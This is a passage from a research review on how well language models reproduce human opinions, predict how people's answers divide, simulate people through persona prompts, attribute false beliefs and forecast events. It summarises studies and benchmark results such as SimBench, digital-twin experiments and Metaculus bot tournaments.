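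To estimate the effect of size, the researchers compared 23 models from six families. Within families, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of 8.6 percentage points in the combined score (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 13.4). This is direct evidence that larger models give the majority's answer more often. But the evidence comes partly from 1,602 statements that people had classified as facts, such as that the Pope leads the Catholic Church, and a model can match the majority on those by learning the truth.

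Size also mattered less than the differences between families. Flan-T5-XXL scored 80.4%, almost the same as GPT-4's 80.6%, and ranked above Falcon-180B, which is about 16 times its size. In the Llama 2 family, the smallest model did best, scoring higher than about a third of the people. The 70-billion-parameter version scored higher than 7% of them, and the 13-billion-parameter version scored higher than almost none.

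Users' preferences did not clearly predict the scores either. On the website LMArena, people vote for the better of two models' replies. Among the 24 models rated there, the correlation between rating and combined score was 0.22 (interval −0.21 to 0.57). This was not statistically significant, but the data don't rule out a moderate link.

### When a model disagrees with the majority it predicts

On average, a model's own answer differed from its prediction of the majority's answer for about 10% of statements. For example, Claude 3 Opus disagreed with "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree, as 12 of 21 did. A model that could only repeat the typical human answer would have given the same reply when asked for its own view and when asked for the majority's.

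It would be a mistake to treat every split as a case like this one. When the two yes-or-no answers differ, exactly one of them matches the human majority, so:

awareness − consensus = (share of statements where only the prediction matches) − (share where only the model's own answer matches)

Nguyen and colleagues found that most models had roughly equal consensus and awareness scores. The consensus score measures how often a model's own answer matches the majority's, and the awareness score measures how often it correctly predicts the majority's answer. If a model's answer and prediction differed on 10% of statements and the prediction was always right on those, its awareness score would be 10 points higher than its consensus score. For the scores to be roughly equal, the prediction must be wrong in about half of the cases where the two differ. GPT-3.5 made this mistake on "Experience is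 imperative to run a country". It gave a 95% probability to agreeing, but only a 40% probability to most others agreeing. In fact, 86% of people agreed.

Some splits may also be accidental. The researchers took the more probable of "yes" and "no" as the model's answer, so a model close to 50% on both questions could split because of a small difference in wording.

A model that knows cats dislike getting wet will agree with the statement and expect others to agree, so the other 90% of answers don't show that models copy the majority. The splits mostly involved aphorisms, which are rarely strictly true or false, so they don't show that models put truth ahead of popular belief either. Asking the same pair of questions about a false statement that most people accept would be more informative. A truth-tracking model that also understands public opinion should answer "no" for itself and "yes" for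 most people.

A model can agree with the majority without reproducing how divided people are. In a second analysis, the researchers treated a model's probability of "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would agree. They gave each statement a score for how close to unanimous the population was and how well its members predicted the majority. Across statements, the Falcon models' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.19, 0.37 and 0.43 for the models with 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters. But the correlation was 0.33 for GPT-3.5 and only 0.13 for the newer GPT-4o. Many newer models gave probabilities close to 0% or 100%, which the researchers think probably comes from post-training.

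Even the best result, 0.43, is well below what is possible. Two random halves of the human sample had a correlation of just 0.60, partly because each half had only about a dozen ratings per statement. By a standard correction for sample size, a model that perfectly matched the underlying population could reach about 0.87 against the full sample.

### Predicting how people's answers divide

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of divided opinion on a larger scale. It combined 20 datasets of human answers, covering political attitudes, moral dilemmas, personality tests and economic choices. Each prompt describes the people surveyed, and 45 models predict what share chose each option. The scoring formula resembles that of the population benchmark described earlier, with an even split as the crude guess, but scores can be negative.

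Distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. A perfect prediction scores 100, and predicting an even split scores 0. If people divide 70 to 30, an even split is 20 points off. A model that predicts 62 to 38 is 8 points off and scores 60, while one that predicts 95 to 5 is 25 points off and scores −25. In practice, the researchers divide a model's distance by the even split's average distance over a whole dataset, because the even split's distance on a single question is zero when people are evenly divided.

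The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored about 34.5, and ten models scored below zero. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

Each tenfold increase in parameters raised scores by roughly the same amount. The assistant versions of Qwen2.5 scored −12.0 at 3 billion parameters, 23.8 at 32 billion and 27.6 at 72 billion. The base versions gained much less between the last two sizes, rising from 12.3 to 13.3.

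SimBench tests models on a factual question, how a group of people answered, so these gains show that larger models predict H more accurately. They are not evidence that larger models adopt typical human opinions. The common-sense study is better evidence about whether larger models also give H as their own answer.

Knowledge does seem to matter. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of academic knowledge and reasoning, at 0.71 with LMArena ratings, and at 0.48 with scores on a mathematics competition. Eight models are too few to compare these figures closely, since a correlation of 0.48 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9. For the same reason, the 0.71 doesn't clearly conflict with the weaker link that Nguyen and colleagues found.

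The strong link with MMLU-Pro makes the two explanations of accurate answers harder to compare. If models with more factual knowledge also predict people's answers more accurately, a better model will usually have learned more about both T and H.

Extra reasoning didn't consistently improve scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it could reason at length before answering, and GPT-4.1's fell from 34.6 to 33.1. The smaller o4-mini gained about one point from more reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3 gained 0.3. Hu and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning is too rational to match people's often instinctive choices. Another possibility is that a model can't work out from first principles how many Latin Americans trust their government, and has to know the figure or guess it from similar surveys.

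The way researchers ask a model how opinion is divided also affects the result. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, had 727 Americans rate the morality of actions in 144 short scenarios, from −4 to 4. They then asked four models for their own ratings 500 times per scenario. The spread of these answers poorly matched the spread of human ratings. Asking a model directly for the average and standard deviation of people's ratings generally worked better, as did asking GPT-5 what share of people would choose each number. As with population statistics, a model may give the right share when asked for it but not reproduce that share over many separate answers.

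The models' own ratings were very close to people's average judgments, with correlations across scenarios of 0.93 for GPT-3.5 and 0.97 for GPT-5. However, Qwen-3-32B had the smallest average squared error, so the study doesn't suggest that larger models always come closer. High correlations are also easier to achieve when scenarios range from plainly good to plainly bad. On 36 questions about family and gender roles from a survey of 32 countries, GPT-4.1's estimates of the average answer correlated at only 0.68 with the real averages.

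### One answer where people disagree

The narrowing of answers can be extreme. In an early experiment, reported in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) repeated 14 psychology studies with a version of GPT-3.5, running each about 1,000 times at temperature 1. In six of the studies, at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a central question, although people's answers varied. The researchers called this the "correct answer" effect, because the model seemed to answer questions of opinion as if they had a correct answer.

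They then reversed the order of the options. The table lists all nine near-uniform answers, with the share of people who gave each one in Many Labs 2, a large project that had repeated the same studies.

| The model's answer | People (%) | Model, original order (%) | Model, reversed order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is politically conservative | 23 | 99.6 | 0 |
| Prefers a film star's kiss to $50 | 51 | 100 | 100 |
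| Prefers a 1% chance of the kiss to a 1% chance of $50 | 47 | 100 | 54 |
| Wrong to push a man in front of a trolley to save five | 83 | 100 | over 99 |
| Would let a commercial use footage of them | 54 | 99.7 | 92 |
| Would travel for a discount on a cheap item | 49 | 100 | 100 |
| Would travel for the same discount on an expensive item | 32 | 100 | over 99 |
| Full blame for a harmful side effect | 49 | 100 | 94 |
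| Full praise for a helpful side effect | 1 | 99.2 | 4 |

Three of the nine answers depended on the order of the options. The model described itself as strongly conservative when that option came last, and as strongly liberal in 99.3% of runs when the strongly liberal option came last. A researcher who used only one order would have reported a firm political identity, when the model was only favoring the last option.

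The other six answers mostly stayed the same when the order was reversed, so the order can't explain them. In four of the six, the model gave the most common human answer. A model would do this if post-training had the same effect as a low temperature, making it choose the most common answer almost every time.

The discount questions don't fit that explanation. When the discount was on the expensive item, 68% of people would not travel for it, but the model always chose to. The saving is the same in both versions, so a consistent shopper would make the same choice each time. The model's answers were more consistent than people's and further from the typical human answer.

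Hu and colleagues later measured how post-training affects predictions of human answers by comparing 13 base models with their tuned versions. Tuning raised SimBench scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The gain shrank steadily as people became more divided, with a correlation of −0.94 between the entropy of their answers and the gain. It reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of about 76 to 24 when there are two options. Above that entropy, tuned models did worse than base models.

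The researchers attribute this to two opposing effects. Tuning helps a model follow the instructions, which they estimate added 6.5 points on average. It also makes the model's predictions less even, which subtracted 1.7 points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because they read base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters but asked tuned models to write out percentages. They chose the method that suited each type of model best.

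### Answers drawn toward an ideal

Several studies suggest that models' answers shift toward what people ought to think or do. If post-training only narrowed the answers, models would settle on the most common human answer instead. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini simulated respondents to the 2020 American election survey. On most questions, its answers shifted toward the socially desirable option. On racial diversity and drug addiction, nearly all simulated respondents gave the same answer, while real people's answers were spread over several.

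The experiment above in which a model gave the average, the ideal and a sample value for everyday quantities is weaker evidence than it appears. *Exploring Value Biases* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024), the early version of that work, lists GPT-4's answers for all 36 categories. The model's averages range from 0.55 computer crashes a week to 2,400 calories a day, but 32 of the 36 sample values lie between 2 and 6. For daily calories, the sample averaged 3.7.

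When asked for the first number that came to mind, GPT-4 seems to have given a small number whatever the topic. The ideal number of lies, parking tickets or cigarettes is lower than the average, so small numbers often fall on the ideal side of the average. A model that answered 3.3 to everything would have landed on that side in 26 of the 36 categories, two more than GPT-4.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers invented a hobby called "glubbing" and showed GPT-4 how many hours each of 100 people spent on it, about 45 on average. Each figure had a grade from A+ to D−, with more glubbing described as healthy and graded higher in one version, and less in another. GPT-4 tended to give figures on the better-graded side of the average when asked for the first number that came to mind, but it reported the average accurately in every version when asked for it. The shift therefore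 didn't come from misjudging the average, though a model might reasonably have taken the health advice in the prompt as a hint about what to answer.

The final version, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, appeared in 2025 and covers many more models. According to the researchers' summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), answers from 15 models on 500 concepts leaned toward the ideal, more strongly in larger models and in those with post-training. A habit of giving small numbers is a less likely explanation for that trend, since answering habits usually weaken as models get larger. The models' ideals also often differed from people's, so leaning further toward them would not necessarily bring answers closer to those of any human group.

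Predictions of other people's behaviour show a similar tilt. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* compared how well 120 base models and their tuned versions predicted about 10,000 decisions that people made in multi-round games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and cooperation. The base model did better in 213 of 235 comparisons, and its advantage grew with model size. In bargaining, the typical gap between the two models' correlations with human decisions rose from 0.22 for models below 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with 14 billion or more.

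Tuned models did better on games played once, winning 57 of 71 comparisons, and on choices between lotteries, winning 62 of 90. In the single-round games, people's choices were fairly close to the textbook solution, and so were the tuned models' predictions. In games with several rounds, people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges. The researchers conclude that post-training makes models predict approved behaviour, so their predictions are accurate only when people behave that way.

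Another possible explanation for the games is that base models are better at picking up a pattern from a long record of earlier moves. That would also explain why tuned models won more comparisons in the first round of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion, when there was no earlier record, and lost from the second round on.

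## Asking a model to answer as an ordinary person would

A model that has learned both the correct answer to a question and the answer people usually give should be able to produce either one on request, while a model that has learned only the usual answer can give only that. Researchers can test which is the case by comparing a model's direct answers with its answers to a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a described person would. In some of these experiments, models told to answer as ordinary people were more accurate than real people, which is hard to explain if the models only imitate people.

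The table applies the test to the immigration item, where the true share is 14% and the public's average guess is 30%.

| Direct answer (%) | Answer as a typical person (%) | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | The model has learned only the typical human answer |
| 14 | 30 | It has learned the true figure and can also give what people say |
| 14 | 14 | It has learned the true figure, but either hasn't learned what people say or doesn't use it |

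The last row shows hyper-accuracy, in which a model playing a person answers more accurately than such people do. This indicates that the model has learned more than typical human answers, though it may have learned those as well. The middle row is also ambiguous, because a model could reach 30% by adjusting the true figure for how people misjudge small groups.

The paired questions about "you" and "most people" in the common-sense study follow the same logic. Hyper-accuracy could also explain why GPT-3.5's simulated British households reflected some differences in official inflation figures that real households missed.

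### Simulated people who know the melting point of aluminium

People's guesses about a quantity usually vary widely, even when the average is accurate. In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton reported 787 guesses of an ox's weight. The median was within 1% of the true weight, but the middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds. A model that has learned how people answer should reproduce that variation.

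In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies* (2023, first released in 2022), Aher, Arriaga and Kalai had OpenAI models simulate people answering ten general-knowledge questions. Five questions, such as how many bones an adult has, came from an earlier study with 52 participants, and the researchers wrote the other five. They identified each simulated participant only by a title and surname, such as Ms. Olson, and sampled answers at temperature 1.

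With text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model from 2022, most simulated participants gave exactly the right answer to every one of the ten questions, such as that aluminium melts at 660°C. The same happened with ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the five older questions, while answers from earlier models varied more.

This counts against the idea that the models had learned only how people answer such questions, since real participants gave scattered and often wrong estimates. The five new questions also had no published survey results for a model to copy. But the correct answers were in reference works. People who don't know the melting point of aluminium rarely write down a guess, so nearly every passage that mentions it gives the right figure. A model that only matched the frequencies in its training text would therefore be hyper-accurate on this question, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the models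 were imitating what people write rather than how they answer surveys.

The prompt may also have contributed, because a surname gives no hint that the person doesn't know the answer. That explanation doesn't apply to a story Aher and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write about Alice, a five-year-old thinking about a trip to the moon. Alice overhears that the moon is 238,900 miles away. Using her fingers and toes, she does arithmetic that no five-year-old could do, correctly working out that driving there at 60 miles per hour would take 3,982 hours, or 166 days.

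The researchers suspect that post-training causes hyper-accuracy, because the earlier models didn't show it. Those models were also less capable, so the comparison can't establish whether post-training or greater knowledge is the cause. It does show that more capable models aren't always better at imitating people. In the same study, larger models reproduced human behavior more faithfully in three other experiments, including a simulation of Stanley Milgram's research on obedience. In that simulation, 75 of 100 simulated participants kept giving electric shocks to the end, compared with 26 of 40 people in the original experiment.

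### More detail about the person

Newer studies give the model far more information about a person than a surname. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built each "digital twin" by giving a model one person's answers to more than 500 questions. They ran 19 new studies with the people and their twins, and calculated accuracy as 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the width of the answer scale.

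| What the model received | Accuracy (%) | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 74.8 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6 | 0.15 |
| No description of the person | 73.4 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, without a model | 62.9 | 0.00 |

Giving the twins hundreds of a person's answers made them barely more accurate than a model given no information about the person, although it improved the correlation. Peng and colleagues list "hyper-rationality" as one of five ways the twins distorted human behaviour.

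*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) gives examples of this from classic tests of judgment. One concerns probability matching. When an outcome occurs 70% of the time, the best strategy is to guess it every time, but many people guess it only about 70% of the time. All the models chose the best strategy, compared with 30% of people. None of the models showed denominator neglect either, which is the tendency to prefer 9 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10 because 9 is more than 1.

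These tasks call for a strategy rather than a remembered figure, so the explanation for the aluminium question doesn't directly apply, although textbooks do explain the best strategy for many of them. The models also didn't always fail to make human errors. DeepSeek V4-Flash was the only one to reproduce the direction of the sunk cost effect, people's tendency to continue with something because of what they have already spent on it.

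### Items the simulated person has never heard of

A prompt can state that the person being simulated lacks a piece of knowledge. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models then answer as if that were true. They call it knowledge leakage when something the person couldn't know affects the simulated answer.

Leakage is hard to detect in ratings, which have no correct answer. Researchers at the company Dalpha paired each real item with an invented one whose name had a similar form. For example, they paired psyllium husk, a dietary supplement, with "Psyllyer humb". If the simulated person has heard of neither, the two should get about the same rating. A consistent difference suggests that the model is using what it has learned about the real item.

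The researchers chose 178 obscure items from six areas, 88 with a favourable record and 90 with an unfavourable one. To find invented twins for them, they started with 1,158 made-up names and discarded 697 that at least one of the models they planned to test claimed to recognise. Five models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families then rated the items on seven-point scales, answering as people who knew little about the subject.

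Even when the prompt said that the person had never heard of the item, the models rated favourable real items 0.324 points above their twins (95% confidence interval 0.243 to 0.407). The gap ranged from 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.41 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 72 of the 88 items scored higher than their twins.

In a separate test, the researchers gave two of the models the same statement and asked whether the person knew the item. Each model answered 96 such questions about 24 real items and never answered yes. A researcher who checked a simulated survey only with recognition questions would have concluded that the instruction had worked.

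The low-knowledge persona largely worked. In a version without the explicit statement, models playing an expert rated the favourable items 5.51 on average. Models playing a person with little knowledge rated them 3.89 and their twins 3.37. The persona therefore removed about three-quarters of the difference between an expert's rating and the rating of an unknown name.

For items with an unfavourable record, the average gap was close to zero, but the gap was positive in some areas and negative in others. The table shows the real item's rating minus its twin's when the prompt stated that the person had never heard of the item.

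| Area | Favourable items (points) | Unfavourable items (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | 0.29 | −0.57 |
| Food additives | 0.51 | −0.15 |
| Skincare | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Supplements | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Brands | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Civic organisations | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| All areas | 0.32 | 0.08 |

For chemicals, the question was how safe the item is to use around the home, which is what the unfavourable record is about. For brands, it was how likely the person is to buy from the company. There, even a company with a bad record scored higher than one that doesn't exist. Lee and colleagues separate two possible influences, the familiarity of a real name and the content of its record:

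familiarity = (favourable gap + unfavourable gap) / 2

content = (favourable gap − unfavourable gap) / 2

The familiarity effect is −0.14 for chemicals and 0.57 for brands, while the content effect is 0.43 for chemicals and −0.06 for brands. This calculation assumes that familiarity helps both kinds of item equally and that good and bad records have effects of the same size. The researchers grouped the areas by type of question only after seeing that the average was near zero, so confirming the contrast requires a new experiment.

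The largest gap in the study is that no people rated the items. Someone who has never heard of psyllium husk still knows what a husk is, and might prefer it to a "humb" for that reason alone. The invented names evidently carried hints too, since without a persona the models rated twins of favourable items 0.79 points higher than twins of unfavourable ones. Some of the 0.324 could therefore be a reasonable reaction to the words, which real people would share.

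Even so, the result suggests that a model can be hyper-accurate after it has learned how people answer. It may have learned that the public guesses 30% and still answer closer to the true figure of 14% when it plays a member of the public, because a persona prompt doesn't fully suppress the true figure's influence.

### Who believes false claims

Surveys about misinformation show directly which errors people make. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) uses three such surveys, two American and one South Korean, with 1,571 participants in total. Models were given a profile of each participant, including age, politics, trust in science and the people the participant talks to. They then answered as that participant when asked whether a claim was accurate and whether the participant would share it.

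Few Americans believed some of the claims, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, but others were much more popular. For example, half of the participants in the climate survey agreed that one eruption of Mount Etna releases more carbon dioxide than all human activity.

| Survey | Correlation of belief with sharing, people | Same, models | Variation in belief that profiles explain, people (%) | Same, models (%) |
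|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.61 | 0.93 | 7 | 83 |
| Climate | 0.42 | 0.96 | 10 | 76 |
| Pandemic politics | 0.34 | 0.75 | 23 | 74 |

The models' simulated people held beliefs that largely followed from their profiles, and they shared what they believed. Real people are much less predictable. The models gave too much weight to attitudes such as trust in science and almost none to participants' social networks, which did help explain what people believed and shared.

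Part of this regularity comes from the analysis. Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of several models before calculating these figures, which reduces random variation, whereas the human figures come from one answer per person.

The correlation between simulated and real beliefs was 0.24 for health, 0.29 for climate and 0.32 for politics. For health and climate, that is about as high as the profiles allow, since a statistical model fitted to people's own answers explained 7% and 10% of the variation, equivalent to correlations of about 0.26 and 0.32. The language models had evidently learned which kinds of people tend to believe such claims, but not how weak the tendency is.

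The researchers used two measures of how far the simulated answers were from the real ones, but neither shows the direction of the difference, so these results can't settle whether the simulated people were too sceptical, as hyper-accuracy would predict. Hu and colleagues found more severe failures when they asked models to predict how a whole group would answer. On a set of questions about conspiracy beliefs, even the best models often did worse than a guess that every option was equally popular. They suspect that post-training discourages models from representing such views. If so, a model's failure to give a common false answer may be due more to what developers reward than to what the model has learned.

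### How people change their minds

Simulating opinions tests only whether a model can reproduce people's answers. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. The participants read three Reddit comments on each topic and then gave their views again. Six models simulated each participant's second answer from the same comments and a profile that included the first answer.

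Five of the six models showed no significant overall lean toward agreement or disagreement. Their average error on the five-point scale ranged from 0.64 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.82 for GPT-5 Mini. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, leaned to one side and had an average error of 0.90. These results are limited evidence that the models can predict people's answers, because people often kept their original view and a program that repeated their first answer would also have come close.

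The models changed their answers more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and most gave too many neutral answers. They also couldn't identify which comments people had found convincing. The correlations between the models' and the participants' rankings of the comments were all within 0.04 of zero.

When the models had to guess the first answer as well, all six guessed too few strong opinions, and their second answers then differed significantly from people's. The models couldn't work out what someone thought about penalty shootouts from their age, education and personality scores. When the models did receive the first answer, removing the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference.

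Pohl and colleagues also tested models of different sizes from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. The average error generally fell as size increased, although the two-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse than the smallest one. Larger models were no less likely to lean to one side. Larger models therefore seem to match individual answers more closely in this task, unlike in the aluminium experiment, where a model could give the correct answer instead of the human one.

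### Do base models make more human mistakes?

If post-training causes hyper-accuracy, base models should imitate people better than post-trained models do. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that they do. They say a base model in effect picks a plausible speaker and continues as that speaker would, while a post-trained model responds only as an assistant.

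The researchers compared seven base models with their tuned versions on real conversations, measuring how well each model predicted what a person said next. Base models predicted human text about as well as their own, while tuned models predicted their own text very well and human text much less well. The best results came from having a base model write several candidate replies and a tuned model select one. But these experiments concern how people talk, and a model can sound like a person without making the same factual errors.

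Other evidence is mixed. Pohl and colleagues followed OLMo 3 through its post-training and found no general trend in how well it simulated changes of mind. Hu and colleagues tested Centaur, a version of Llama trained on records of psychology experiments. Centaur scored 8.5 at predicting group answers, better than the base model, but the ordinary tuned version of the same model scored 16.6. Centaur gained by keeping the variety of people's answers, which ordinary tuning reduces.

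Losing that variety can produce false findings. Researchers often report the effect of an experiment as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. A difference of 0.3 points with a spread of 1 gives d = 0.3. If a model reproduces the difference exactly but shrinks the spread to 0.2, d rises to 1.5. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), the average error in d was 0.80 for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model and between 1.25 and 3.90 for three stronger models. In one experiment, the stronger models gave the same answer for every participant they simulated in a given condition.

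The researchers attribute their results to post-training, but the models also differ in size, data and developer. None of these studies ran the direct test, which would compare base and tuned versions of one model on factual questions that most people get wrong, with and without a persona prompt.

### Accepting that a speaker is wrong

Playing someone who holds a false belief may be harder for a model than recognising that someone holds it. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 13,000 questions to test recognition. It contains 500 true statements on subjects such as history and medicine, and 500 false ones made by changing a detail. In one task, a user states a belief and asks whether they hold it. The correct answer to "I believe that humans use only 10% of their brain. Do I believe that?" is yes, even though the belief is false.

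The final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 and covers 24 models. Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief* that GPT-4o correctly answered 98.2% of questions about true beliefs but only 64.4% of those about false ones. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models often corrected the claim instead of confirming that the user believed it.

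The newer models in the study correctly attributed false beliefs to a third person, such as James or Mary, 95% of the time, but to the user only 62.6% of the time. So the models could represent a false belief as someone's belief, and a more likely cause of the failure is training that rewards assistants for correcting their users. People also rarely ask others "Do I believe" something, so a model could take the question as a request to check the claim. Asking "Do I really believe" instead of "Do I believe" lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs from 94.2% to 63.6%.

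Smaller open models have more trouble with other people's beliefs too. In the false belief task, someone moves an object while a character isn't looking, and the model has to predict that the character will search the old location. Trott, Taylor and colleagues tested 41 open models in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* and found that only 34% were sensitive to what the character knew. Larger models were more sensitive, so the ability to answer from someone else's belief instead of the truth seems to improve with size, even though models don't always use it when they answer as a person would.

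*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (August 2026) tested ten models and found that the problem with users' beliefs persisted but depended on the verb. When the user wrote "I vaguely remember", models were 50 percentage points more accurate on true information than on false. With "I seriously doubt", they were 14 points more accurate on false information. Models that checked the facts in their written reasoning did worse on false beliefs than those that didn't, which supports the idea that the models judged whether the claim was true instead of answering the question about the user. Adding a single instruction could reverse the failure, so in those cases the models had the information they needed to answer correctly.

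## Questions whose answers no one had published

Questions about events after a model's training cutoff are strong tests, because the model can't have read the outcome or what people said about it. The same is true of surveys whose results nobody had published by then.

Such a test is convincing only if the event comes after the model's real training cutoff, which can be later than the official one if post-training added newer information. The model must also have no way to look up the outcome or other people's forecasts. Finally, people must answer the same questions at about the same time, because a model may give the typical human answer even to a question that wasn't in its training data.

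### Scoring a forecast

Most forecasting questions ask how likely an event is. The true value is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The usual measure of error, the Brier score, is the average over many questions of:

(forecast probability − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score on a single question is weak evidence of skill, because an event with a 70% probability fails to happen three times in ten. Over many questions, a model that copies people's forecasts gets the same score as those people, so a model that scores better has done more than copy.

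The extra step may not involve knowing more about the events. Suppose a crowd gives many events an 80% probability, and 90% of them happen. The crowd's Brier score on them is 0.10. A model that copied the crowd but changed every 80% to 90% would score 0.09 without knowing anything else about the events. Developers apply corrections like this. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting website Metaculus, describes a system that scored 0.0934 on 177 past questions, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. The system had scored 0.0999 before the correction, and nobody applied the correction to the crowd's forecasts.

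### From the public's level to the professionals'

In an early test, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) gave 12 models 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. The models answered within days of each question's opening, before the outcomes were known. Their combined forecasts were not significantly more or less accurate than those of the tournament's 925 human forecasters.

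With only 31 questions, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. Three of the models had internet access and could have found human forecasts. The models also leaned toward "yes", with an average forecast well above 50% even though nearly half of the events didn't happen.

A larger comparison, *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), was less favourable to the models. It introduced ForecastBench, which regularly tests models on new questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo did only about as well as the median forecast from members of the public, even when given news articles and, on some questions, a crowd's forecasts. They did significantly worse than superforecasters, people with consistently strong records in forecasting tournaments.

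Models have since overtaken the public on ForecastBench. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that the public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd within a year.

Metaculus compares bots, which are programs built around language models, with professional forecasters on the same questions at the same time. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one and does the same for the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is:

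100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Did the professionals have a statistically significant lead? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
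| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means giving the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means about 0.3% less. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calls the summer lead too small to confirm that the professionals were really ahead (p = 0.935), though this statistical tie doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. In the spring, when the teams shared 99 questions, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37.

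The best individual forecasters were still human in the summer. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team made it worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. The weaker bots probably made some of the same mistakes, which combining forecasts can't remove.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a contest mainly for people. Bots can enter but can't win prizes (Metaculus, 2026). On 20 August 2026, a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). AI systems finished first and second in September. No AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). The top places in one contest depend partly on luck, so the comparison with the professional team is better evidence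 of bots' general accuracy.

### What the bots could look up

Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts, so the bots can't have copied them. Metaculus's own bots received each question, its background and a news summary, but no crowd forecast. Other people's bots searched more widely. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, used several search services and could have found a prediction market on the same event. The tie therefore doesn't show that bots can match professionals without using any human forecasts.

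These scores also depend on what a model finds through search, not only on what it learned in training. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one system's Brier score became 3.6 times as high in a live test when its developers removed search.

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and for these the standard prompt on the main leaderboard includes the platform's human forecast from about ten days earlier. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied this number. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the ones in the prompt and were identical on 26 of 122 questions. Copying gave it a good score because prediction markets are usually accurate.

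Several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and recent systems answered different questions, so the institute, which runs the benchmark, has to compare the two groups by statistical extrapolation.

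*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared runs of ForecastBench's own models with and without the market forecasts to see how much the forecasts help. The table shows scores on market questions, on an index where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's models without the market forecast | 51.5 |
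| The same models with the market forecast | 68.1 |
| Repeating the market forecast unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system, the leading AI entry | 76.6 |

The models did barely better than always answering 50% when they weren't given the market forecast. Once they had the forecast, they would have done even better by simply repeating it. The first two figures are medians over 30 runs, so they don't measure what the best current models can do.

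Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market forecast, and none did significantly better after correction for multiple comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Both had access to the market forecasts, so their results don't show how well they would have done without them.

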